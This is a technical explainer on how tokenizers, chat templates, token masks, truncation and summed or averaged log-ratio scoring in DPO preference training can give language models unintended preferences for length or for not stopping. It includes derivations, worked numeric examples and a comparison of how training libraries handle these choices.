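# How tokenization and sequence scoring create unintended preferences in preference training

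## How a response becomes a preference score

Preference training is a stage of language model training that usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. For each prompt, a judge (a person or another model) compares two responses and marks one as better, and training then raises the probability of that response relative to the other. The outcome depends on both the judgments and how the training program turns each response into a number. Many programs add up one term for every token, the small unit of text that a language model reads and predicts. The result can then change with the token count, how the text was split into tokens, the language and the layout, even if the judges didn't mean to reward any of these.

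Here, a model "prefers" one response to another if it gives the first a higher score or probability, whether or not the model wants anything.

### Tokens and tokenizers

A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or byte, or a control symbol that stands for no visible text. A tokenizer is a program that uses a fixed vocabulary to split text into tokens and join tokens back into text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Both the vocabulary and the way text is split vary between models. Barolo gives the example of "strawberry", which different models split into different pieces.

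Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the procedure. The vocabulary starts as single characters or bytes. The algorithm repeatedly merges a pair of neighbours that often occur together in a large body of text and adds the result as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the learned merges until none applies. Common strings end up as one token and rare strings as several, so some languages need more tokens per word than others. A tokenizer's average number of tokens per word in a language is its fertility.

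A tokenizer's splits can look arbitrary. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing", which form the same word. Even a string as short as "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible token sequences, and a language model gives each some probability. Strictly, the text's probability is the sum over all of them, but standard practice is to score only the sequence the tokenizer produces. The others usually have little probability, so leaving them out changes the total only slightly, but the score is still for one particular way of splitting the text.

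### Chat templates

A chat model only continues a single sequence of tokens, so software has to flatten a conversation into one. It does this with a chat template, the fixed text and control tokens that mark who is speaking and where each message ends. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models built from the same base, Mistral-7B. One wraps each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while the other puts a role label in front of every speaker's message. Templates vary even more across model families. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records entirely different token sequences for the same speaker role, and *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) notes that families also use different end tokens, the control tokens that end a model's response.

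The template affects scoring because it determines where the response starts and ends. The markers before the response are part of the prompt, while the end token is part of the response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states such a convention. Its token counts include the end token but exclude the prompt and the padding, which is filler that makes all sequences in a batch the same length.

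### From token probabilities to a response's probability

At each position a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and on the response so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $|y|$ for its number of tokens, end token included. The model itself is $\pi$:

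$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Hundreds of factors below one soon multiply to a number too small for a computer to store accurately. Programs therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For example, a tokenizer might split the response "Yes." into "Yes" and a full stop, followed by an end token. The policy, which is the model being trained, might assign these three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The reference model is a frozen copy used to measure how far the policy has moved. In this example, it assigns the same probabilities except for the full stop, which it gives 0.125.

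| Token | Policy probability | Its logarithm | Reference probability | Its logarithm | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 |
| full stop | 0.25 | −1.386 | 0.125 | −2.079 | 0.693 |
| end token | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0 |
| Whole response | 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.05 | −2.996 | 0.693 |

The three policy probabilities multiply to 0.1, and their logarithms add up to −2.303, which is the response's summed score. Dividing this by the number of tokens, three, gives an averaged score of −0.768. The last column holds the log-ratio, which is the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference model. The log-ratio for the whole response is 0.693, because the policy assigns the response twice the probability that the reference model does. All of that 0.693 comes from the full stop. Multiplying it by a constant called beta, here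 0.1, gives 0.069, the response's implicit reward in direct preference optimization (DPO), the method derived below.

The product includes the end token's probability. Without it, the product would be the probability that a response *begins* with "Yes.", whatever comes after.

Each extra token lowers a response's summed log-probability or leaves it unchanged, because a log-probability is never above zero. Extra tokens may raise or lower a sum of log-ratios, depending on whether the policy gives them a higher or lower probability than the reference model does.

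### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Either a human or a model can judge the responses. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used recipes. In the first, several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 grades four of the answers. The highest-graded answer becomes the chosen response, and a random one of the other three becomes the rejected response. In the second, the model about to be trained writes five answers, a small scoring model ranks them, and the top and bottom answers form the pair.

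A comparison says which response won and not by how much. To get from comparisons to scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to infer the strength of sports teams from match results. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

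The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation below depends on this.

The assumption is made for convenience. The survey of preference methods *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists ways it fails. People's choices are sometimes circular (they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), and different judges want different things, so no single reward fits them all.

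The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction. Engineers take a language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train it to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model of this kind reads tokens but does not add up token scores, so any dependence on length or layout has to come from training. DPO has no separate reward model. It computes the reward from the policy's own token probabilities, and so the sum enters the score itself.

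### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal that the older method already had. The policy should earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy generates. Beta sets the weight of this penalty, so a large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model.

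Because both terms are averages over the same responses, they fit under one average, and a little rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The lower line of the fraction is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not add up to one. Dividing it by its own total, $Z(x)$, repairs that and defines a policy $\pi^*$:

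$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The goal is now $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

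Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. The way round it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the matter, is to read the result in reverse. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy also reveals the reward for which it would be best. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

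The Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and drops out. What remains is the implicit reward, beta times the response's log-ratio. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and $s_\theta(y)$ as a short name for the implicit reward, it reads

$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

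Asking the policy to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible then yields the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is again the margin, this time between two implicit rewards. The original experiments used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

To continue the example, suppose "Yes." is the chosen response, with an implicit reward of 0.069. The rejected response has probability 0.02 under the policy and 0.04 under the reference model, so its log-ratio is −0.693 and its implicit reward is −0.069. The margin is 0.139, which corresponds to a 53.5% probability that a judge would pick "Yes.", and the loss is 0.626. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every loss is 0.693.

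The margin also controls how strongly a pair affects the model's update. Each pair has weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.47 for the pair above, and 0.12 once the margin reaches two.

### Why the derivation gives a sum

The sum over tokens comes from $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the log probability of the entire response, rather than from a separate step in the derivation. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The penalty is also a sum over tokens, because it measures how far the policy departs from the reference model over the whole response, and that departure accumulates token by token.

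An averaged score does not follow from the same steps. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model applied to the reward per token, $r(x,y)/|y|$. Subtracting the two rewards would then leave behind

$$\beta \log Z(x) \left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

which vanishes only if both responses have the same number of tokens (or in the accidental case where $Z(x)$ is one). The quantity that nobody can compute would be back in the loss. Methods that average simply leave it out, and Huang and colleagues point out that they thereby pursue a different goal, reward per token instead of total reward. That may still be worth doing on practical grounds.

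The sum of token log-ratios also follows from a derivation that treats each token as a separate decision. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) assigns each token its own reward and shows that, for the best policy, beta times a token's log-ratio equals that token's reward plus the change it causes in expected future reward. When these terms are added over the response, the expectations at intermediate positions cancel, leaving the total reward minus the expected reward at the prompt. Both responses share the same prompt, so this last term cancels when their scores are compared.

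The sum therefore follows from the premises. It may still cause harm in practice, because the derivation describes a policy that has already reached the optimum for a reward that fits the judgments, while real training uses a finite set of pairs and stops before reaching that optimum.

### Label bias and scoring artifacts

Label bias is an unintended preference already present in the judgments. A scoring artifact is an unintended preference that comes from how a program tokenizes and scores the responses, and it can arise even if every judgment is sound.

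Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when asked only which summary covered the important points better. Human judges preferred the DPO model's summaries to those of a model trained by reinforcement learning 58% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them only 47% of the time. When the prompt also asked for concision, GPT-4's figure rose to 54%. The researchers used these judgments for evaluation, but anyone who labelled training pairs with the first prompt would put the same preference for length into the labels, and no scoring formula would remove it.

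Summing log-ratios over tokens can make a response's score depend on its length. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 300. Their summed log-ratios are 1 and 3, so with beta at 0.1 the longer response's reward is higher by 0.2, even though the policy has changed equally per token. If training had lowered every token's log-probability by 0.01, the shorter response's reward would be higher by the same amount. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, averages the log-ratios because, under the sum, the reward gap between responses of unequal length partly reflects length and not quality. In methods that drop the reference model and sum plain log-probabilities, the bias is always toward shorter responses, since longer ones tend to get lower sums, as Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) observe in *SimPO*.

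Either fault can leave a model with a preference that no judge expressed. The loss contains no record of why a response won. If chosen responses tend to be longer or have more headings, training can widen the margins by making length or headings more probable in general, including on prompts where a judge would have picked the short plain answer. A scoring artifact changes which pairs influence training most and which changes are enough to widen their margins. A shift of 0.01 on each of 300 tokens moves a response's reward as far as a shift of 0.03 on each of 100, so many tiny changes unrelated to quality can produce a large margin. The pair's weight then falls, and the model may not learn the difference that the judge noticed.

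Label bias and the effect of the sum are hard to tell apart in a finished model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models on a public set of dialogues in which chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and on a set of summaries with a similarly small gap. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths typical of the data. The four-token gap is label bias, but it is far too small for simple imitation to explain the increase. Park and colleagues link the excess length to the policy's drift into kinds of response that the judges never compared, where no judgments constrain the implicit reward. Their result does not isolate the contribution of the sum, which would require a comparison that keeps the labels fixed and changes only the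 scoring.

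## Checking which tokens are counted

Comparing scoring rules requires knowing which tokens a training run scores. The program records this in a mask, with a 1 for each token whose log-probability enters the sum and a 0 for each token left out. A wrong mask rarely stops a run, because the loss still falls and the margins still grow, so the first check is to print several pairs token by token, with their mask values, and read them.

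### Printing the scored tokens

A useful printout has one line per token, showing the token's text (with spaces and line breaks made visible), its mask value, and its log-probability under the policy and the reference model. Half a dozen pairs are enough if they include a very short response, one near the length limit, a conversation of several turns, and a response that uses a tool. The first scored token should be the first piece of the response, and the last should be the end token unless it was deliberately excluded.

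Automatic checks can miss a mask that counts the wrong tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends building the mask segment by segment, together with the sequence. The program should then halt unless the mask and the sequence have the same length, every mask entry is 0 or 1, and at least one entry is 1. A mask that counts the whole prompt passes all of these checks. It also passes a check that every loss is 0.693 before training starts, because the two models still assign the same probabilities to all tokens, including those counted by mistake.

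Counting the prompt by mistake doesn't change the margin when scores are summed. A token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, so the prompt has the same log-ratio in both sequences and cancels. When scores are averaged, which people do to remove a length preference, the same mistake introduces one. Suppose a 400-token prompt has a log-ratio of zero, and two responses of 100 and 300 tokens have a log-ratio of 0.01 on every token. The correct average is 0.01 for both. Counting the prompt changes the averages to 1/500 and 3/700, or 0.0020 and 0.0043, so the longer response scores more than twice as high.

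Text that the model did not write can also appear after the prompt. When a response includes a search or a calculation, it contains the tool's output, and *What Broke & Why* warns that scoring such text trains the model on words it had no control over. The two tool outputs in a preference pair usually differ, so their scores don't cancel even when token scores are summed. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the guide to DPO in the company's TRL library, allows tool outputs inside the chosen and rejected responses. In *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, a code change that albertvillanova (2026) proposed for TRL, the library's mask is 0 for each prompt token and 1 for each token after the prompt. This mask counts tool outputs unless some other step removes them.

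### Where the response begins

A tokenizer may merge the end of the prompt with the start of the response. The tokenizers of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two families of open models, have single tokens for a colon followed by two line breaks and for a full stop followed by two line breaks. Suppose a prompt ends in "Answer:" and one response opens with two line breaks. If the program encodes the whole text at once, the colon and the line breaks become one token. If the program then masks as many tokens as the prompt has when encoded alone, it masks the merged token, and the line breaks go unscored. If the other response starts directly with a word, the last prompt token differs between the two responses. The DPO derivation requires the same prompt for both responses so that the uncomputable term $Z(x)$ cancels.

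Encoding the prompt and the response separately and then joining the two lists of tokens gives an exact boundary. It also matches what happens in use, where the model receives an encoded prompt and adds tokens to it. (Text that a model sampled may still come back as different tokens when a program encodes it again, which is a separate problem for training on sampled responses.)

Chat-template headers cause a related error. Some programs find the response by searching the sequence for the header that introduces it. The Hugging Face forum post *Tokenizers might cause a potential failure in TRL’s DataCollatorForCompletionOnlyLM* describes how this search can fail in an older TRL component. The component encoded the header by itself, but the header became different tokens in the middle of a conversation, so the search could miss it.

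EasyDeL, another training library, checks the text itself. It applies the template to the prompt alone and to the prompt plus response, and raises an error unless the second text begins with the first. This catches templates that format earlier messages differently when another message follows. It can't catch a token that merges the end of the prompt with the start of the response, because the text hasn't been tokenized yet.

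The data format also matters. TRL applies the chat template automatically to conversational data, but whoever prepares plain-text data has to add any markers. TRL also accepts pairs with no separate prompt and infers the prompt from the text they share, but Hugging Face recommends giving the prompt explicitly.

### Padding

Padding tokens should never count toward the score. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on the Ling models, describes padding both responses to the maximum sequence length so that the pair stays together. This is harmless as long as the mask is 0 on every padding token.

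When a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL uses the end token for padding. A mask that excludes every token equal to the padding token will then also exclude the real end token, so the run unintentionally trains without it. Building the mask from token positions, as TRL does, avoids this.

Hugging Face warns that custom batching code must truncate sequences before padding them. With left padding, a short response sits at the right-hand edge of the batch, so truncating from the right after padding removes its ending even though the response was within the length limit.

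### The end token in DPO

Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the best-known decision to mask particular tokens in DPO. Llama 3 can write several messages in one turn, for instance one to a tool and one to the user, so its responses contain header tokens that mark each message's source and destination, as well as termination tokens. Meta's researchers removed both kinds from the loss for chosen and rejected responses. When the loss included these tokens, the researchers saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or abruptly produce termination tokens. They hypothesized that tokens common to both responses give the model a conflicting objective, since the loss raises and lowers their probability at the same time.

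The report gives no measurements for this, and the explanation needs some refinement. Tokens that the two responses share *before* their first difference have identical contexts and cancel exactly. The end token comes after the difference, so its two contexts are not the same and the two pushes need not be equal. Let $z$ be the end token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability $p$. Then

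$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.95 after the chosen response and 0.30 after the rejected one, perhaps because the rejected response breaks off oddly. Training on this pair raises the end token's logit after the chosen response in proportion to 0.05 and lowers it after the rejected response in proportion to 0.70. To the extent that the model treats the two contexts alike, the end token becomes less likely everywhere. If the probabilities were reversed, it would become more likely. Either of Meta's two faults could therefore appear, depending on the data. This explanation is derived from the loss, and Meta doesn't report testing it.

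In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a therapist in dialogues with autistic children, first on example dialogues and then with DPO on 912 preference pairs, most of which differed by small edits. They then gave each model a reference answer and found that DPO had substantially lowered the probability of the end token where that answer stopped. On test prompts meant to provoke mistakes, the average output grew from 9.54 to 17.76 tokens, and the rate of repeated four-word sequences rose from 0.98% to 4.13%.

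Truncation is very unlikely to be the cause, because the responses in the pairs averaged only 13 to 16 Chinese characters. The labels may explain some of the extra length, since chosen responses were about a quarter longer than rejected ones, but they don't explain the repetition. Lai and colleagues point to drift on tokens that both responses share. Their remedy halves the weight of shared tokens in the rejected response and doubles the weight of the tokens that differ. This brought the end token's probability close to its earlier level. Outputs averaged 7.75 tokens, with 0.33% repetition. Reducing the weight of shared tokens nearly to zero made results worse, and Lai and colleagues suggest that these tokens help keep the model stable.

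Nearly identical pairs may be especially prone to such drift. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of structured records that differ in a few labels and share almost all their brackets, field names and punctuation. They used the DPO gradient to show that much of the update can go to this shared material, and that the margin can widen while some correct labels become less probable.

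A model may have several end tokens, so it also matters which one a run scores. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) studies a case outside DPO, in which a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities and its answers grow too long. The experiments vary only how termination is handled, for example by mapping different end tokens to a single one. In a DPO run, the printout should show the token that the deployed model will use to stop.

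### What truncation does to a pair

Every run has a limit on sequence length, because long sequences use a lot of memory. TRL's default is 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response together. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the limit of 1,024 apply to the response alone, and take a chosen response of 1,400 tokens and a rejected one of 600. The program keeps the start of each. The chosen response loses its last 376 tokens, including its end token, and the rejected response stays whole. With $a_t$ for the log-ratio of the token at position $t$, the margin is

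$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{1024} a_t^{w} - \sum_{t=1}^{600} a_t^{l}\right]$$

The end token appears once in this formula, as the 600th term of the second sum, which is subtracted. Training widens the margin, so it lowers the probability of ending there, and the chosen response has no end token to offset this effect.

The downward push on the end token's logit grows as the token's probability, $p$, falls. At the start of training, with beta at 0.1 and the pair's weight at 0.5, the push is $0.05\,(1-p)$, which is 0.005 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.025 when $p$ is 0.5. Only the growing margin weakens the push, by reducing the pair's weight. If $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the token's log-ratio is −2.303 and the margin gains 0.23. To gain as much from the chosen response, training would have to raise the log-probability of each of its 1,024 remaining tokens by about 0.0022. A single token unrelated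 to the judge's reasons can therefore supply the whole margin, and the resulting model would stop at a natural stopping point about one time in eleven.

The effect is reversed when only the rejected response is over the limit. If the rejected response has 1,400 tokens and the chosen one has 600, only the chosen response keeps its end token, so training makes stopping more likely. The net effect depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains, which is easy to count before training. If judges tend to favour long answers, more pairs will have only the chosen response over the limit. Truncation then turns the label bias into a scoring artifact as well, and the model learns both to write long answers and not to end them.

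All this follows from the formula, and direct measurements are hard to find. The nearest experiment suggests a smaller problem than the derivation does. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) proposes POET, which cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one. If the end token counts as part of the response, only the shorter response keeps it in every pair of unequal length. Yet with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, DPO scored 24.7 on these pairs, against 12.9 on uncut pairs. The shorter response is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so the opposing effects on the end token may largely cancel. Cutting further, to 75% of the shorter length, removes the end token from both responses, and this raised the score to 26.7. That would fit a small harm from the unmatched end tokens, but the extra cut changes other things too,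 and the benchmark score doesn't measure the end token's probability.

### What the libraries do

Under albertvillanova's proposal, TRL would always keep the start of an over-long sequence. In the discussion, a TRL maintainer compared several libraries and found that most of them do this. The maintainers decided to keep the existing setting, partly because they might later add an option to drop over-long pairs, which the maintainer thought made more sense. The table applies each rule to the example pair.

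| Rule for over-long responses | Where it occurs | Effect on the pair of 1,400 and 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | Default in TRL and torchtune, mostly in LLaMA-Factory | Only the rejected response has an end token |
| Keep the end | Option in TRL and torchtune | Both have an end token, but the chosen response loses its opening |
| Keep the start and force the last token to be the end token | OpenRLHF | Both have an end token, the chosen one at an arbitrary point |
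| Drop the pair | Axolotl | The pair has no effect |
| Cut both to the shorter length | POET | Only the rejected response has an end token |

Two of these repairs cause new problems. If the limit covers prompt and response together, as in TRL, keeping the end of the sequence leaves the chosen response with its last 1,024 tokens and no prompt, while the rejected response keeps up to 424 tokens of prompt. The two scores are then conditioned on different prompt text, so $Z(x)$ no longer cancels. Forcing an end token restores the missing training signal for that token, but training then raises the probability of stopping at token 1,024 of an unfinished answer, possibly mid-sentence.

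EasyDeL offers separate length limits for the prompt and the response, so a long prompt can't use up the response's allowance. It also adds an end token to every response when it encodes the data. If the chat template has already added one, the printout is worth checking for a duplicate.

### Masking, keeping or dropping

Keeping the end token fits the DPO derivation, which scores complete responses, and makes sense when both responses are complete. The drawback is the kind of drift that Lai and colleagues measured, so anyone who keeps the token should track its probability at the end of held-out good answers, along with output length and repetition.

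Masking the end token removes the uneven push on it, but the pair then no longer teaches the model where to stop. Something else has to keep the stopping behavior stable, because every update still alters parameters that the end token shares with all the others. Meta's researchers added a second loss term, with a weight of 0.2, that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. They credit this term with maintaining the desired formatting and preventing the chosen response from becoming less probable. They describe both changes together, so the benefit of the mask alone is unknown.

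A mask can also exclude far more than control tokens. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the most common tokens out of the DPO sum but keeps them as context for the model. On one public set of human comparisons, 69 tokens made up 55.1% of all response text and 85.9% of the overlap between chosen and rejected responses. These tokens contain little of what judges respond to. Given only the frequent tokens of each response, a reward model agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 61.4% when given only the remaining tokens.

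AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark in which a model judges answers and a statistical correction adjusts for length. Masking about 50 tokens raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on it from 50.43% to 53.06%, but masking about 25 lowered it to 48.15% and masking about 100 lowered it to 42.70%. Because the useful range is so narrow, the method needs tuning on each new dataset.

The paper's rule masks any token that makes up more than 0.2% of response text, and the resulting lists for three tokenizers all include an end token. An end token occurs once per response, so it exceeds 0.2% only if responses average fewer than 500 tokens. On data with longer responses, the rule would not mask it. Someone who adopts the method could therefore change whether the end token is counted just by changing datasets, and only the printout of counted tokens would show it.

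Dropping over-long pairs keeps the remaining pairs intact but loses judgments on long answers. If chosen responses exceed the limit more often than rejected ones, the filter removes more wins than losses by long responses, and the remaining labels favour short answers more than the judges did. Raising the limit avoids this but takes more memory. For most runs, it is reasonable to raise the limit as far as memory allows, then drop the few pairs that still don't fit and count them by which response was too long. If many pairs are dropped or the counts are very uneven, masking the end token in the truncated pairs is the better compromise.

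### Which tokens count towards length

Methods that average token scores should count exactly the tokens they sum. In the earlier example, "Yes." had an averaged score of −0.768 over three tokens. Leaving the end token out of both the sum and the count gives −2.079 over two tokens, or −1.040. Leaving it out of the sum but not the count gives −0.693. The difference nearly vanishes in a response of several hundred tokens, so counting errors mostly distort comparisons that involve very short answers. TRL's averaged version of DPO divides by the number of unmasked tokens, which keeps the sum and the count consistent. Averaging also changes the incentive to stop, which is why REFA, a method for averaged scores, controls the end token separately.

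*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* is a good example of how to report such rules. Besides the rule for token counts described earlier, it includes one for over-long pairs. The limit of 4,096 tokens applies to each complete sequence of prompt and response, including template and termination tokens. If either sequence exceeds the limit, the program gives the whole pair zero weight and excludes it when averaging the loss over the batch. These details let another team rebuild the mask and work out what happens to any pair.

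## Measuring how much length drives the score

Once the mask is right, the next step is to measure how much the number of counted tokens affects the score. Log-probabilities and log-ratios behave differently, and treating them as alike makes published findings seem to conflict. Longer responses have lower summed log-probabilities, so a method that favours probable responses should make a model terse, but DPO, which compares log-ratios, often makes models wordier.

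### Why length can push the score either way

Suppose a model gives the tokens in each of two responses an average log-probability of −1. If one response has 200 tokens and the other has 100, their total log-probabilities are −200 and −100. DPO subtracts the reference model's total from each. Before training, the reference model gives the same totals, so both log-ratios are zero and the gap of 100 doesn't affect the margin.

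Once training starts, log-ratios can take either sign. Write $n$ for the number of tokens in a response and $\bar a$ for their average log-ratio. The margin is then

$$m = \beta\,(n_w \bar a_w - n_l \bar a_l)$$

Length multiplies the average token's contribution to the score. The table shows the margin when beta is 0.1 and every token in both responses has the same log-ratio, so the responses differ only in length.

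| Log-ratio of every token | Chosen 200 tokens, rejected 100 | Chosen 100 tokens, rejected 200 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| −0.01 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

*Limite 1B* is therefore right that the summed margin grows in magnitude with the number of tokens, but the margin's sign depends on whether the average token has gained or lost probability.

In real pairs the average log-ratios differ too. Rearranging the formula separates the two influences:

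$$m = \beta\left[\frac{n_w+n_l}{2}\,(\bar a_w-\bar a_l) \;+\; (n_w-n_l)\,\frac{\bar a_w+\bar a_l}{2}\right]$$

The first term measures how much better the chosen response does per token. The second is the length difference times the general level of the log-ratios. Suppose the average log-ratio per token is −0.01 in the chosen response and −0.03 in the rejected one. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the first term is 3, the second is −2, and the margin is 0.1. If the lengths are swapped, the second term becomes +2 and the margin rises to 0.5, although the per-token advantage is the same.

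Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a rival explanation of wordiness based on raw probabilities. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability. The derivative for the chosen response, divided by the one for the rejected response, has size $\pi(y_l)/\pi(y_w)$. A long chosen response has a tiny probability, which makes this ratio huge, so they conclude that DPO concentrates on raising the probability of long chosen responses.

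The conclusion doesn't follow, because training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, and a tiny probability also responds very little to them:

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \theta} = \pi\,\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \theta}$$

Multiplying by this factor cancels the probability in the denominator, so the gradients of both responses' log-probabilities get the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Raheja and Pochhi state a similar asymmetry for derivatives with respect to log-probabilities, but those two derivatives are equal in size.

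### From the first update onwards

At the first step, every pair has the same weight of 0.5, but the gradient still has one term per token. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected response has 100, the gradient has 200 terms that raise token probabilities and 100 that lower them.

The end token shows how this can change output length. Consider a change in the end token's logit, $z_{\text{end}}$, that applies equally at every position, and let $p_t$ be the end token's probability at position $t$. Then

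$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial z_{\text{end}}} = 1 - \sum_{t} p_t$$

The 1 comes from the end token that closes the response. The sum is there because a likelier end token makes it less likely that the response continues at all the earlier positions. DPO adds this quantity for the chosen response and subtracts it for the rejected one, so the 1s cancel. The net push on the logit at the first step is

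$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\sum_{t} p_t^{\,l} - \sum_{t} p_t^{\,w}\right)$$

If the end token's probability averages 0.005 per position, the sums are 0.5 for the rejected response and 1.0 for the chosen one, and the push is −0.025, which makes stopping less likely. Swapping the lengths changes the push to +0.025. If every pair with a longer chosen response is matched by a pair with the lengths swapped, these pushes cancel across the dataset, so the first update reflects whatever length difference the labels contain.

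Later updates can upset that balance because the pairs' weights become unequal. In the earlier example with negative log-ratios, the longer-chosen pair had a margin of 0.1 and therefore a weight of 0.475, while the shorter-chosen pair had a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.378. Longer-chosen pairs would then influence training more, even if the dataset held equal numbers of both.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports this pattern in a plot of DPO loss against length difference for 1,000 random pairs. The loss was larger where the chosen response was longer, as the formula predicts when the average token has lost probability.

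Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the effect with the opposite sign in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. They argue that a longer chosen response inflates the margin and so contributes more to the update. But an inflated margin lowers a pair's weight, so such pairs could dominate only by having more gradient terms. Logging the average log-ratio during a run shows which account applies to that run.

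### What happens to output length

In the best-known case, Park and colleagues saw answer length double with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Chosen responses in their dialogue data were about four tokens longer than rejected ones, and in the summarization data chosen responses averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. These gaps are only about 0.05 standard deviations of length for dialogue and 0.2 for summaries.

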